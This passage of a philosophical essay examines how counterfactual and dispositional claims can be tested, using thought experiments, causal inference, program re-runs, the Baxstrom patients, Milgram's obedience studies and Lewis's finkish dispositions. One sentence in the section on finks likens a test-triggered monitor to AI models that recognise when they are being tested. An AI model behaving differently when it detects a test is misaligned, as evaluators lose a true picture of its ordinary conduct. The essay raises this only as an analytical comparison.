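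Brown regards this as a priori knowledge of nature, meaning knowledge that doesn't rest on experience, since Galileo used no new data. He also argues that the result isn't a truth of logic, because the speed of a falling body might have depended on its colour. Galileo's argument would not rule out red things falling faster than blue ones, since tying two red things together doesn't produce anything redder. Brown's explanation is that in a few thought experiments we perceive a law of nature directly, with the mind's eye. If he is right, we can sometimes judge an unrealised case without inferring the answer from a generalisation that rests on actual cases, so the fourth premise is false.

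In *Why Thought Experiments do not Transcend Empiricism*, John Norton argues that thought experiments are arguments in picturesque form. They can teach us about the world only if their premises already contain knowledge of it.

He supports this with pairs of thought experiments that lead to opposite conclusions. In one pair, a helicopter rotor moves a mass m of air downwards each second at speed v, giving a lift of mv. Doubling its radius gives it four times the area, so at the same rotational speed it would move 4m each second. If we then halve the rotational speed, the air moves at v/2 and the mass falls to 2m, so the lift is still 2m × v/2 = mv. Repeating these steps without end leads to an infinitely large, stationary rotor with a lift of mv. But a stationary rotor of ordinary size has no lift, and doubling its size doesn't change that, so an infinitely large one should have no lift either.

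Real experiments can conflict too. In 1921, D. C. Miller repeated the Michelson–Morley experiment and reported signs of the earth's motion through the ether. Einstein suggested that small temperature differences in the equipment might be responsible. Physicists can check equipment for such faults. When two thought experiments conflict, Norton says, at least one of the arguments has a false premise or a bad step, so we have to look for the fault in the arguments.

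On Norton's approach, Galileo showed that two Aristotelian claims conflict: heavier bodies fall faster, and a light body slows a heavy one tied to it. We can see this conflict without making any observations. But as Norton says of arguments that end in a contradiction, logic doesn't determine which premise to give up. An Aristotelian might decide that the two bodies become one when joined, and that the lighter part no longer slows the heavier part.

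We could do the same with the ticket program. Suppose that, according to its manual, the program buys every ticket that no other ticket outranks, and also buys exactly one ticket per journey. If two tickets tied for first place, the manual couldn't be right about that journey. We still don't know whether the program would buy one ticket, buy both or crash. So an imagined case can refute something in one way, by showing that several general claims can't all be true if the case arises. It can't show which claim is false, or what would happen.

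Schrenk (2004), in *Galileo vs. Aristotle on free falling Bodies*, thinks Brown is wrong to take the further step to equal speeds. That step assumes that nothing except weight could affect speed, and Brown's own example of colour shows that this isn't a truth of logic. Brown also mentions that cannon balls dropped from a tower land before musket balls dropped with them. In a vacuum they fall at the same speed, but we can't tell from the tied balls alone whether air matters.

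Brown fairly objects that even if Norton can rewrite every thought experiment as an argument, it doesn't follow that people were using the argument. We judge which of two people is bigger by looking at them, although counting their molecules would give the same answer. But the question here is what justifies a thought experiment's verdict, however people arrive at it. Norton points out that we have no way to tell when the mind's eye has misperceived a law, whereas we soon learn that we see worse in weak light and judge depth poorly with one eye covered. Brown answers that people were right to trust their eyes long before they understood how vision works. But those people could check what they saw by walking up and touching it.

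The dispute matters less for the ticket program than for physics. Brown claims direct insight in only a few cases, and he accepts that it can be mistaken. Even someone who shares his view has no reason to think that we have such insight into a purchasing routine.

### The missed flight

Later evidence can overturn a counterfactual even though its antecedent never held. Dorothy Edgington (2008), in *Counterfactuals*, describes a traveller whose car breaks down on the way to the airport. He tells the mechanic, "If I had caught that plane I'd be half-way to Paris by now." The mechanic, who has been listening to the radio, replies that the plane crashed, so the traveller would be dead. In the example, a rare chance event brought the plane down, and the traveller's absence had nothing to do with it. The traveller's remark would have been very reasonable before take-off, but after the crash the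 mechanic seems to be right.

Phillips discusses a similar case, in which Chump calls heads while a coin is in the air, and how it lands is pure chance. It lands tails, and Chump seems right to say that he would have won if he had bet on tails. Nobody could have established that before the coin landed. Ahmed's *Out of the Closet* explains why such cases are a problem for a simple theory of counterfactuals, which says that our confidence in "if A had occurred, B would have occurred" should equal the chance of B given A at some earlier time when A could still have happened. In Chump's case that chance was one half, but once the coin has landed tails we are nearly certain that he would have won. Edgington's remedy is to use the earlier chance of B given both A and any later facts that bear on B and that A would not have affected, such as the crash or the way the coin landed.

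The mechanic infers his verdict on the traveller's claim, although it may look as if the claim failed a test that required no one to make its antecedent true. He relies on the crash, which actually happened, on the fact that such crashes usually kill the people on board, and on the assumption that one more passenger would not have prevented this one. He was not testing any generalisation. The radio report changed the background facts, which correspond to the third line of the argument about the sleeper, about last night's card and checkout form. If we learn this morning that the operator's website was down all evening, we should withdraw the claim that the program would have bought the sleeper, but we have no new reason to doubt that it buys what it ranks first when the website is working.

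The crash does refute one generalisation, that everyone who catches that flight gets to Paris, because the other passengers caught the plane and did not get there.

### One person, two treatments

Statisticians meet the same obstacle whenever they ask what a treatment did to someone. The statistician Paul Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, writes Yₜ(u) for the response of a unit u if it receives a treatment t, and Y꜀(u) for its response if it receives a control c. The effect of the treatment on u is the difference

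Yₜ(u) − Y꜀(u).

But we can observe only one of the two terms. If a fourth-grader spends the year on a new arithmetic programme, we never see the score the same child would have got with the standard one. Holland calls this the fundamental problem of causal inference.

One way around this problem is to estimate the average effect of the new programme instead of its effect on a single child. If some children follow the new programme and others the standard one, and the experimenters assign the children well, the difference between the two groups' average scores estimates the average effect over the whole population. This raises the possibility that we can also use experiments to learn what proportion of a group would have responded in a certain way under a treatment its members did not receive.

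The computer scientists Shpitser and Pearl (2012), in *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested*, work out when this is possible. They call a counterfactual testable if we can compute its probability from the results of experiments. The simplest example involves a condition that either holds or doesn't. Suppose that thousands of copies of the ticket program are in use, each with its own settings. Let x mean that a copy ranks the sleeper first, x′ that it does not, y that it buys the sleeper, and yₓ that it would buy the sleeper if it ranked it first. Then

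P(yₓ) = P(yₓ | x) P(x) + P(yₓ | x′) P(x′).

We want P(yₓ | x′), the share of the copies that did not rank the sleeper first that would have bought it if they had. For the copies that did rank it first, what they would have done is what they did, so P(yₓ | x) P(x) is just P(x, y), the share of all copies that ranked the sleeper first and bought it. Rearranging gives

P(yₓ | x′) = [P(yₓ) − P(x, y)] / P(x′).

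Suppose that 20% of copies rank the sleeper first in ordinary use and 95% of those buy it, so that P(x, y) = 0.19. Engineers then take a random sample of all copies and set the ranking to put the sleeper first, and 75% of the sample buy it. Of the 80% of copies that don't ordinarily rank the sleeper first, the share that would buy it if they did is therefore (0.75 − 0.19) / 0.8, or 70%. This is lower than 95%, perhaps because the owners who like night trains have also entered their passport details.

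This is a precise and well-supported claim about copies that never ranked the sleeper first, but every purchase used to support it was made by a copy that did, either in ordinary use or in the experiment. Extending the result to the other copies requires assuming that the engineers changed only the ranking, and that a copy responds to a ranking in the same way whether it computed the ranking or an engineer set it. Shpitser and Pearl acknowledge that real interventions can have side effects, but they treat the ideal intervention as a useful abstraction, like the derivative in calculus.

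Other counterfactuals need stronger assumptions. If three different tickets might come first, the equation has two unknown terms instead of one, and we can't solve it without knowing more about the causes. Shpitser and Pearl represent this knowledge as a graph without loops. An arrow from one variable to another means that the first may directly influence the second, and a two-headed arrow means that an unmeasured factor may influence both. Leaving out an arrow means assuming that there is no such influence, and most of the graph's assumptions are of this kind. Given a graph, their procedure either produces a formula for the counterfactual in terms of experimental results or shows that no such formula exists.

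Some counterfactual questions cannot be answered from experiments, even if we know the result of every possible one. Suppose half the patients who take a drug in a trial recover, and so do half of those who don't take it. The drug may do nothing, with half of all patients recovering whether or not they take it and the other half staying ill either way. Or half may recover only if they take it and the other half only if they don't. Any trial would give the same results in both situations, but the share of patients who would recover only with the drug is zero in the first and 50% in the second. We can settle the matter by assuming that the drug never prevents a recovery, which rules out the second situation, but the trial gives us no reason to assume this.

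Shpitser and Pearl show precisely which verdicts about unrealised cases follow from actual results plus a causal model. The model is itself a set of general claims about what influences what, so their work is not an exception to the argument. *Spatio-Temporal Graphical Counterfactuals* (2024) makes a related point about falsifying the counterfactuals that researchers infer from causal models. For this it requires consistency, the assumption that what a unit did under the treatment it received is what it would have done under that treatment, and positivity, which means that every kind of unit has some chance of receiving each treatment. Without positivity we can only extrapolate. The record of 300 purchases fails positivity for the sleeper.

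### Making the antecedent true later

If nobody knows what the program would have done last night, we might put the sleeper at the top of the list tonight. Suppose we do, and the program buys it. This is a proper test of the simple rule, because the antecedent is actually met and the program could have done otherwise. The result also counts heavily against the day-train rule.

Tonight's purchase still doesn't test what would have happened last night. It is evidence about last night only if the program responds in the same way on both nights. Holland notes that experimenters who apply a control and then a treatment to the same thing usually assume that the response to the control doesn't depend on when they apply it, and that the control doesn't affect the later response to the treatment. These assumptions are often reasonable. If someone flicks a light switch and the light comes on, we are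 confident that the room would have stayed dark if he had left the switch alone. But Holland says we would be less sure if the light had been going on and off by itself all evening.

A failure tonight would also be only indirect evidence about last night. If the program ranks the sleeper first and buys nothing, the claim that it always buys what it ranks first is false. Whether it would have bought the sleeper last night depends on why it failed tonight. The claim about last night may well be true if the card expired at midnight, but it is almost certainly false if the program has never been able to order a berth. We also need to consider whether our intervention changed something else about the program.

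For many things the required generalisation is so well supported that nobody mentions it. If a sugar lump dissolves today, we don't seriously doubt that it would have dissolved yesterday. The generalisation is less secure for a person who turns down a job in March and accepts it in June, because the refusal and the events of the next three months may have changed what she would do.

### Running the program again

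We can return a program to an earlier state and change one thing, which we can't do with the child or the job applicant. Suppose the engineers saved the program's complete state last night, just before it ranked the tickets, along with everything it received from outside and its random seed. (A seed is a number from which a program computes its apparently random choices, so the same seed gives the same series of choices.) The engineers can restore the saved state, put the sleeper first and let the program continue.

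This largely removes Holland's problem. Restoring the state erases any effect of the earlier run, so we need not assume that the program has stayed the same since. The engineers can also check whether the time of the run matters by running the program again without any change, a hundred times if they like, and seeing whether it buys the day express as it did last night. Holland's scientist studies a piece of equipment carefully and then assumes that its response to the control today would match an earlier one, but can never be certain of this. The engineers can't be completely certain either, but they can compare the replay with the original run step by step until any remaining difference would be very surprising.

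Strictly speaking, last night's case remains unrealised. The re-run is a new event in which the antecedent is met, and it bears on last night only through the generalisation that the same code, starting from the same state with the same input and seed, does the same thing. That generalisation isn't about trains or rankings, and there is far more evidence for it than for the simple rule. It can fail when there is a hardware fault, when the result depends on which of several processes finishes first, or when the program reads something the engineers did not save, such as a clock. If the unchanged re-run doesn't reproduce the original purchase, the engineers know that something like this has gone wrong.

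How much we can learn from a re-run depends on the antecedent. To test a claim that begins "If the sleeper had cost £20 less", the engineers only need to edit one fare in the saved data. They can change the program's stored ranking just as easily. But some descriptions of a program's state don't correspond to any single stored item. If someone says "if it cared more about comfort" and no part of the code represents comfort, the engineers have to decide what change would count as making this true, and different changes might lead to different purchases.

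The outside world is a more serious limit. Last night's log contains the replies that the day operator's website sent to the program. It doesn't contain the sleeper operator's reply to an order for a berth, because the program never placed that order. The engineers could write a stand-in for the sleeper operator's website, but then the result would depend partly on their beliefs about how the site would have replied, including whether a berth was still free. A re-run is therefore better evidence of whether the program would have placed an order than of whether it would have ended up with a ticket. The engineers also can't re-run the events that produced the program, so a re-run can't show what the program would be like if a different team had written it.

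If the program draws one random number before it looks at the ranking, the re-run keeps that number, as Maudlin's treatment of chance requires. But if it draws a number for each berth in a sleeper and none for a day train, changing the ranking changes how the program uses its random numbers, so later steps receive different numbers even though the seed is the same. A single re-run then shows only one thing that might have happened. To support a claim about probability, the engineers can run the program with a thousand different seeds and report that it bought the sleeper in, say, 990 of the runs.

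### What evidence remains

The argument rules out one kind of evidence for a counterfactual with a false antecedent, which is observing whether the consequent followed in that case. The statistician Philip Dawid went much further in 2000, arguing that we should avoid counterfactuals in causal analysis because we can't test them directly and so risk drawing conclusions that the data don't support. Shpitser and Pearl reply that we need counterfactual analysis to find out which of these claims the data can support and what we would have to assume to support the others. For example, experiments determine the probability of every counterfactual if the relevant causal relations are all linear, and whether they are linear is an ordinary scientific question.

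Dawid's warning applies well to claims like the one about the patients who would recover only with the drug, where people can easily mistake an assumption for a finding. It is too strong as a general rule, because we rely on counterfactuals when we draw conclusions from tests. In one of Edgington's examples, a doctor rules out a liver problem because the blood test was normal and would have been abnormal if there had been one. The conditional makes the blood test informative even though, if the doctor is right, its antecedent is false. The doctor believes the conditional because other patients with liver problems had abnormal results.

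Evidence can also make us give up such a claim. Edgington imagines telling someone that he will get a shock if he touches a wire. He doesn't touch it. She applies a circuit tester and finds that the power is off, so she admits that he wouldn't have got a shock. The tester's reading is evidence because people have found that wires with no current don't give shocks.

Edgington doesn't think that counterfactuals are true or false. On her view, to accept one is to be confident of the consequent on the supposition that the antecedent held, and there need be no further fact about what would have happened. If 90% of the red balls in a bag have a black spot and you didn't pick a red one, it was 90% likely that you would have got a spot if you had. She doubts that even God could know whether you would have. But someone can still be wrong about the 90%, and can find out by counting the balls. Similarly,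 someone who says that the program would have bought the sleeper can be corrected without last night having gone differently. They should withdraw the claim, or at least become much less confident, if an engineer finds the line that cancels night trains, if other copies rank sleepers first and don't buy them, or if a faithful re-run ends without an order.

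## What is learned when the antecedent is made true

A prediction can give someone a reason to prevent the case that would test it. In the first book of Samuel, David has rescued the city of Keilah from the Philistines and is staying there with his men when he hears that King Saul plans to besiege the city and capture him. Using an ephod, apparently a divination instrument that gave yes-or-no answers, he asks God whether Saul will come and whether the men of Keilah will surrender him. Both answers are yes. David leaves, so Saul cannot besiege him there and the men of Keilah cannot hand him over.

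In *Middle Knowledge and the Problem of Evil*, Adams (1977) asks what could make these answers true. They would be false as plain predictions, because neither event took place. Sixteenth-century Jesuit theologians read them as conditionals: if David stayed in Keilah, Saul would besiege the city, and if David stayed and Saul besieged it, the men of Keilah would surrender him. They took the story as proof that God knows what free creatures would do in situations that never arise. Adams doubts that either conditional is true. Saul did intend to attack, and the leading men of Keilah may have been cowardly or ungrateful, but a free person can change his mind or act out of character. Saul's intention and the men's character therefore support only the weaker claims that Saul would probably have come and that the men would probably have surrendered David.

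As Adams says, the weaker claims were enough for David to act on. But neither his escape nor the absence of a siege is evidence of whether the warning was right. If a city acted on a hundred such warnings, the record would be the same whether the adviser was always right or always wrong. We could tell which only if someone ignored a warning or became unable to act on it.

### Patients whom a court moved

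Something like this happened in New York in 1966. Johnnie Baxstrom's prison sentence had ended in 1961, but the state kept him in a hospital for mentally ill prisoners. In *Baxstrom v. Herold*, the Supreme Court held that the procedure for keeping him there had denied him equal protection of the law. New York then had to move nearly 1,000 patients from its two hospitals for the criminally insane to ordinary mental hospitals.

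The state had held these patients as dangerous, and while it did, nobody could check what they would do elsewhere. The court's decision applied to all of them, not just those a cautious psychiatrist would have picked. According to *The Community Adjustment and Criminal Activity of the Baxstrom Patients* (1972), about half were in ordinary mental hospitals four years later, 27% were living in the community and 14% had died. Only 3% were in a prison or a hospital for the criminally insane.

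Henry Steadman and Joseph Cocozza, researchers at the state's Department of Mental Hygiene, looked more closely at 98 patients who had gone on to live in the community. Police arrested 20 of them, but arrests were a poor measure of danger. Courts convicted 11 of the 20, on 18 counts, half of them for public drunkenness, disorderly conduct or vagrancy. Some patients also went back to hospital for the same sort of behaviour that got others arrested for violent crimes. Steadman and Cocozza therefore counted violence against people, whether it led to an arrest or to hospital. By this measure, 14 of the 98 patients were dangerous.

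This refutes the claim that most of these patients would be violent if released, but they may still have been more dangerous than other people their age, because 14% could be well above the usual rate.

Steadman and Cocozza also looked for signs that a patient was dangerous. The best were being under 50 and scoring at least 5 on a 15-point scale of criminal history. Of the 36 patients with both signs, 11 were violent, compared with 3 of the other 62. Detaining the 36 would have prevented most of the violence, but 25 of those detained would not have been violent. The rule is therefore wrong about 28 patients (these 25 and the 3 it misses), while predicting that nobody will be violent is wrong about only 14. The rule would probably do worse with new patients, since the researchers chose the cut-offs after seeing the results. If the state had used the rule to decide whom to detain, nobody would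 have learned that it was wrong about the 25.

The court brought about a narrower condition than "if these patients were free". The patients were middle-aged and had spent an average of 14 years in institutions before the transfer, so the results are weak evidence about what they would have done at 25. The court had nearly all of them moved, but not all of them released, and those who stayed in hospital may have been more dangerous than the 98 who left.

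### Forecasts of obedience

Stanley Milgram, a psychologist at Yale, compared what people predicted with what others then did. *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (Milgram, 1963) describes an experiment with 40 men from the New Haven area who had volunteered for what they thought was a study of memory. A rigged draw made each man the "teacher" and an accomplice the "learner". The experimenter strapped the learner into a chair in the next room and attached an electrode to his wrist. The teacher sat at a machine with 30 switches, marked from 15 to 450 volts, and the experimenter told him to give the learner a stronger shock after each wrong answer.

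The learner received no real shocks. At 300 volts he pounded on the wall, and after 315 volts he pounded again and fell silent. If the teacher wanted to stop, the experimenter gave up to four set replies, starting with "Please continue" and ending with "You have no other choice, you must go on".

Milgram described the experiment in detail to 14 Yale students and asked them to predict how 100 Americans of various ages and occupations would behave. On average, the students predicted that 1.2% would continue to 450 volts, and none predicted more than 3%. In fact, 26 of the 40 men (65%) continued to 450 volts, and no one stopped before 300. In *The Perils of Obedience*, Milgram also reports that psychiatrists expected most people to stop at 150 volts, when the learner first demands to be let go, and about one person in a thousand to give the strongest shock. He reports that 25 of 40 gave it.

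The students predicted what people would do in this situation, and Milgram put people in it. But "this situation" can mean at least three things: that the learner is getting painful shocks, that the experimenter tells the teacher so, or that the teacher believes it. The learner never got painful shocks, though the experimenter always told the teacher that he would. The students were presumably thinking of teachers who believed this, but Milgram could not guarantee that his teachers did.

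### Whether the teachers believed it

Milgram worked hard to make the shocks seem real. He had the machine's panel professionally engraved, and every teacher received a real 45-volt shock from it before starting. Afterwards, the teachers rated how painful the last few shocks had been for the learner, and Milgram reports an average of 13.42 on a scale that went up to 14, "extremely painful". Many of the men sweated, trembled or stuttered, and 14 of the 40 had fits of nervous laughter or smiling.

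The psychologists Martin Orne and Charles Holland argued in 1968 that the deception probably failed. According to *Stanley Milgram's Obedience Studies* (Russell, 2024), their objection was that the teachers would have known, if only vaguely, that Yale would not let anyone be seriously harmed in an experiment. Milgram replied that 80.1% of participants later said they had fully or probably believed the shocks were real.

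*Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments* (Perry, Brannigan and colleagues, 2020) reanalysed an unpublished study by Milgram's assistant, Taketo Murata, which compared the participants' beliefs with the shocks they gave. In 18 of Milgram's 23 variations of the experiment, participants who fully believed that they were causing pain gave weaker shocks on average than those who did not. If belief made no difference and each variation were like a coin toss, 18 or more of the 23 would come out this way only about 0.5% of the time.

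Dolan (2019) reports in *Unpublished data from Stanley Milgram's experiments cast doubt on his claims* that the reanalysis used 656 questionnaires. Across all the variations, 56% of participants refused to continue at some point. Gina Perry told Dolan that people who believed the learner was in pain were two and a half times more likely to refuse. An earlier study of 91 conversations recorded right after the experiment found that most obedient participants said they continued because they did not think the learner was being harmed.

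Doubters may have obeyed because they saw no harm in it, or people who had obeyed may have said afterwards that they had doubted, because this made their behaviour look better. It is hard to separate these explanations using the questionnaires, since people filled them in when they already knew what they had done. Perry and colleagues themselves ask how reliable Milgram's questionnaire data are. In *True believers*, Doris, Niemi and Machery (2024) reject disbelief as a general explanation. They argue that it can't easily account for behaviour in the original experiments and the many replications, and that it fits poorly with what participants said about their experience. The sweating and trembling are also hard to explain if the men were sure that nobody was getting hurt, though a man who was unsure might have sweated too.

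Still, we can work out how much disbelief would be needed for the students' prediction to be right. Suppose that Milgram's 80% applied to the 40 men in the first experiment, so that 32 believed and 8 doubted. Even if all 8 doubters went to 450 volts, at least 18 of the 32 believers (56%) did too. If only half of the men believed, at least 6 of the 20 believers (30%) went to 450 volts. For the figure among believers to be 3% or less, all 26 obedient men would have to have been doubters. So disbelief may have greatly inflated the obedience rate, but the students were almost certainly far too optimistic.

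Repeating the experiment in the same way doesn't show how many people would obey if they were certain the shocks were real. Scientific American's *Rethinking the Infamous Milgram Experiment in Authoritarian Times* reports that Jerry Burger repeated it in 2006, with lower voltages and more careful screening, and found obedience "only slightly lower" than Milgram had. But Burger's participants could have had the same doubts as Milgram's. In an undated note that Russell quotes, Milgram suggested paying a volunteer to receive real shocks, after telling him exactly what would happen. He guessed this would make little or no difference to the results. That guess is also a counterfactual, and testing it could harm the volunteer.

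One of Milgram's variations may have been more convincing. Participants brought someone they knew to be the learner, and Milgram's team secretly taught the learner how to react to the supposed shocks. Only 15% of the participants continued to the highest shock level. Perhaps they were less suspicious because they knew the learner wasn't an actor, or perhaps people are less willing to hurt a friend.

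Reassuring Milgram's participants afterwards didn't always convince them. Milgram didn't tell roughly 600 of the earlier participants that the shocks were fake. According to Russell, most were apparently told instead that the labels on the machine were meant for small animals, so the learner had been in less pain than he seemed. One man later checked the obituaries in case he had helped to kill the learner. In a staged test, the experimenter controls what people hear but needs separate evidence of what they believe.

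### When the test changes the thing

A test can mislead even when its condition is clearly met, because meeting the condition can change the thing being tested. The philosopher C. B. Martin imagined a dead wire attached to a machine he called an electro-fink. Whenever a conductor touches the wire, the machine instantly makes the wire live and keeps it live until the contact ends.

Suppose that at noon the wire is dead and nobody is touching it. Current would still flow if a conductor touched it, because Martin's machine would make the wire live. The simple conditional analysis therefore counts the dead wire as disposed to conduct when touched, which is roughly what we mean by calling a wire live. An electrician who touched it with a conductor a hundred times would get a current every time, and might wrongly conclude that it had been live all along. On its reverse cycle, the machine makes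 a live wire go dead whenever something touches it. The electrician's tests would then never produce a current, although the wire was live before each one.

Lewis's *Finkish Dispositions* (1997) addresses an objection about timing. If the machine takes a moment to react, the live wire is still live when the conductor touches it, so some current flows and the simple analysis gives the right answer. If the machine takes no time to react, the example involves instantaneous causation, which we have never experienced and may not trust our judgements about. Lewis replies that many responses take time to complete. Suppose the response is a current strong enough and long enough to electrocute someone. A fast circuit-breaker can then serve as the reverse-cycle machine, because it lets the current start but cuts it off before it can kill.

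The electrician's tests correctly show what happens if something touches the wire while the machine is attached. They are misleading about whether the wire is live when nothing is touching it, and about what would happen without the machine. Similarly, if moving to an ordinary hospital made some of the New York patients less violent, the follow-up is still good evidence about what happens when a state moves such patients, but it doesn't show that the psychiatrists had misjudged them before the move.

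We could add a fink to the ticket program by installing a monitor that replaces the purchasing routine with another whenever a sleeper comes first. A monitor could also react only to signs of a test, which is similar to the worry about AI models that recognise when someone is testing them. In that case the engineers couldn't even learn from the test what happens in ordinary use when a sleeper comes first.

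### When something else blocks or produces the response

A mask blocks the response but leaves the disposition in place, as packing does for a fragile glass. An antidote can do the same for a poison, so if someone swallows both and survives, it would be a mistake to conclude that the poison is harmless. Lewis would rather make the absence of an antidote part of the condition, much as Choi and Gundersen do with the packing, and he suspects that the two approaches may differ only in how they describe the case.

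A mimic produces the response when the disposition is missing. The man who tears up styrofoam dishes when he hears someone strike them is a mimic of fragility. In a more ordinary example from Lewis, Willie is a weakling and a pacifist, but he has a very big brother who is neither, so anyone who bothers Willie gets hurt. Someone who tested Willie by bothering him would learn that doing so is dangerous, but the disposition responsible belongs to the brother.

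Something can have a disposition even if it produces the effect indirectly. HIV kills by weakening the body's defences against other infections, and we still call it a lethal virus. Lewis concludes that whether the process has to be fairly direct depends on the particular concept, since fragility requires this and lethality doesn't.

We can often find a mask or a mimic by looking at how the result came about. Suppose the ticket program ranks the sleeper first and sends an order, but the bank rejects the card because it has expired. The expired card is a mask, and we can tell from the log that the purchasing routine sent the order. Or suppose the program sends no order, but an employee notices and buys the sleeper by hand. The employee is a mimic, and the log contains no order from the routine. In both cases, we would be misled if we checked only whether the traveller got a ticket.

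Finks are harder to find this way, because by the time the response is due, the thing really does have or lack the disposition. We need evidence of what it was like before the condition arose. For the wire, we could use a detector that works without contact. For the program, we could compare the purchasing routine installed now with the one that runs after a sleeper comes first.

### Lewis's revised analysis

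Lewis thought that finks refute the simple conditional analysis, but that a more careful one could avoid the problem. He assumed that a disposition has a causal basis, a property of the thing that helps cause the response. For a fragile glass, this is presumably its molecular structure. In one of his examples, a sorcerer watches over a fragile glass and will cast a spell to toughen it the instant anyone strikes it. The glass would not break if someone struck it, because it would lose its present structure, but it would break if someone struck it and it kept that structure. Both conditionals can be true, as with the dry match and the soaked one.

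On Lewis's account, a thing is disposed to respond to a condition if it has some property such that, if the condition arose and the thing kept the property for long enough, the property would help cause the response. Without the causal requirement, the account would count some tough things as fragile. Suppose a tough green glass would become fragile the moment anyone struck it. If someone struck it and it stayed green, it would break, so being green would be enough to make it count as fragile now, even though its colour has nothing to do with the breaking.

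Even this is not enough. Suppose that a glass breaks only if it has two properties, and that it now has one of them and would gain the other when struck. The property it has now would be part of the cause of its breaking, so the definition would count the glass as fragile already. To avoid this, Lewis requires that nothing else about the glass itself is needed to complete the cause. In outline, his final analysis is as follows:

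A thing x is disposed at time t to give response r to stimulus s if and only if x has at t an intrinsic property B that meets the following condition. For some later time t′, if x underwent s at t and kept B until t′, then s and B would together cause x to give r, and no other intrinsic property of x would be needed as part of the cause.

An intrinsic property is one that a thing has because of what it is like in itself, not because of its surroundings. Having a big brother is not intrinsic to Willie, so it can't give him the disposition. The time t′ can be as late as the response requires.

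In supposing that someone strikes a glass, Lewis holds fixed only the property that would cause it to break. If the glass stayed exactly as it is, it could not bend, vibrate or crack, so it would never break.

His analysis also suggests that one can test for a finkish disposition by making the condition true while preventing the change. The electrician can disconnect the machine, and the engineers can stop the monitor from replacing the purchasing routine. But they have to suspect a fink and have some idea of which property to preserve.

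Hájek, in *Minkish dispositions*, argues that a thing's dispositions can depend on its surroundings as well as on what it is like in itself and the laws of nature. A match in a kitchen is disposed to light, he says, but an exact duplicate in a vacuum is not. He accepts that the sorcerer's glass is fragile but denies that it is disposed to break when struck, because its surroundings include the sorcerer. So he thinks finks refute the simple analysis of ordinary words like "fragile" and "live", but not of the technical phrase "disposed to break when struck".

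Hájek has a different objection to both analyses. Suppose a glass has a 90% chance of breaking whenever someone strikes it. Someone strikes it, and by luck it survives. The glass was still fragile, which is why we call its survival lucky. But since it did not break, no property of the glass caused it to break, so none meets Lewis's condition. The same problem arises if the glass has a strong spot covering a tenth of its surface and someone happens to strike it there. The glass survives, but it is still fragile.

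Saying that the glass would *probably* break helps with the first case but not with the second. The chance of breaking may be close to zero if the blow lands on the strong spot and close to one if it lands anywhere else. According to Hájek, it isn't true that the chance would be 90% if someone struck the glass, because the chance depends on where the blow lands. Such cases are far more common than finks, since most fragile glasses probably survive some blows.

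### Counting responses over a range of conditions

In 2008, the philosophers David Manley and Ryan Wasserman proposed an account that deals with the strong spot. As Hájek reports it, a glass is disposed to break when dropped if and only if it would break in most cases in which someone drops it. These cases differ in, for example, the height of the fall, the angle and the surface below. A strong spot covering a tenth of the glass leaves plenty of cases in which the glass breaks. The account deals with finks, masks and mimics in the same way, provided they are present in only a few cases. It also allows for degrees of fragility, because one glass can break in a larger share of cases than another.

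Barbara Vetter pointed out in 2011 that chance remains a problem. If a glass has a small chance of surviving every fall, then on Hájek's strict view of counterfactuals the number of cases in which it *would* break is zero, however fragile it is. Averaging the chance of breaking over all the cases would avoid this, but it would give the same score to a glass with a 90% chance of breaking wherever it is struck and a glass that always breaks except when struck on a strong spot covering a tenth of its surface. The difference matters to anyone who knows where the spot is, since they can strike the second glass there repeatedly without breaking it.

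"Most" may also be the wrong threshold. Hájek suggests that we can correctly call rattlesnakes disposed to attack when provoked even if they attack less than half the time, because other snakes are much more docile.

The proposal gives testers a reason to vary the conditions and run enough trials. If ten identical glasses each have the same strong spot covering a tenth of their surface, and testers strike each glass once at a random place, there is about a 35% chance that all ten will break and the testers will miss the spot. Striking ten thousand of these glasses in the same place would reveal no more than striking one there.

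We also have to decide which cases belong in the range and how much weight each should get. For the ticket program, we could weight the cases by how often they arise in ordinary use. Milgram's 23 variations have no such weights. In his best-known versions about 65% of people obeyed to the end, but only 15% did when the learner was someone they knew. The finding that 56% of participants refused at some point therefore depends on how many people he tested in each variation. If he had tested more pairs who knew each other, the figure would probably have been higher, even though nobody's disposition to obey would have been different.

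## Preference and choice

Many economists treat a preference as a disposition to choose. When they say that a buyer prefers tea to coffee, they mean that she would take tea if she could have either. For the ticket program, we have used "prefers" to mean "ranks first", and an engineer can look up the ranking before the program buys anything. The sentence "if it preferred the sleeper, it would choose it" therefore has two readings, one for each meaning of "prefer".

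If we read that sentence as a definition, "the system prefers X to Y" means that the system would choose X when it could have either. Replacing "prefers X to Y" with its definition gives "if the system would choose X when it could have either, it would choose X when it could have either", which is true of every system and needs no evidence.

On the causal reading, a preference is a state that leads to a choice in combination with the system's beliefs and the options open to it. The sentence is then incomplete, because someone who prefers the sleeper may take the day express if the sleeper is full, or if she wrongly thinks it is. A fuller version is:

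If S prefers X to every other available option, and S knows which options are available, then S chooses X.

People sometimes take an option that is good enough although they know of a better one, so they do not always choose the option they most prefer. Hausman (2023), in *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, includes the premise that they do among the assumptions behind economists' theory of choice, but treats it as an idealisation. The causal reading of preference therefore gives a hedged generalisation, which people should use only where they have reason to think that such exceptions are rare.

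### Redescribing a failure

Suppose Anna has told her friends for years that she prefers the sleeper train to the day express. For her next trip, both have places at the same fare. She knows this, and she books the express.

On the causal reading, this is a falsifying case if we have good enough evidence that she still preferred the sleeper when she booked. We might decide instead that she had changed her mind, but we would have to look for signs of that. On the definitional reading, taking the express when she could have had either means that she preferred it, so we need no further evidence.

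The engineers could properly test the claim about the program by moving the sleeper to the top of the list, but no such experiment helps with Anna. Even if we offered her both trains a thousand times, we would use each booking to determine both whether she preferred the sleeper and whether she chose it. To test the claim about her, we need a way to tell what she prefers that does not depend on what she then books.

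Defining preferences as choices also weakens explanations of choice. Hausman says that under this definition, the answer to every question about why David chose something is that he preferred it to the alternatives. The economist Ken Binmore, who defends this definition, accepts the consequence. In a passage quoted in *Causal Explanation and Revealed Preferences* (Vredenburgh 2023), he writes that we say Pandora prefers b because she chooses it, not that she chooses b because she prefers it.

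If a preference is a lasting disposition, Anna's preference need not have changed with one booking. Just as a fragile glass can survive a blow, Anna may be disposed to take the sleeper but have booked the express because she was too tired that evening to read the form properly. This view is more plausible, but it gives the speaker another way to avoid refutation. Unless the speaker lists in advance what would count as interference, they can explain away any booking of the express by saying that something interfered.

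### What consistency rules out

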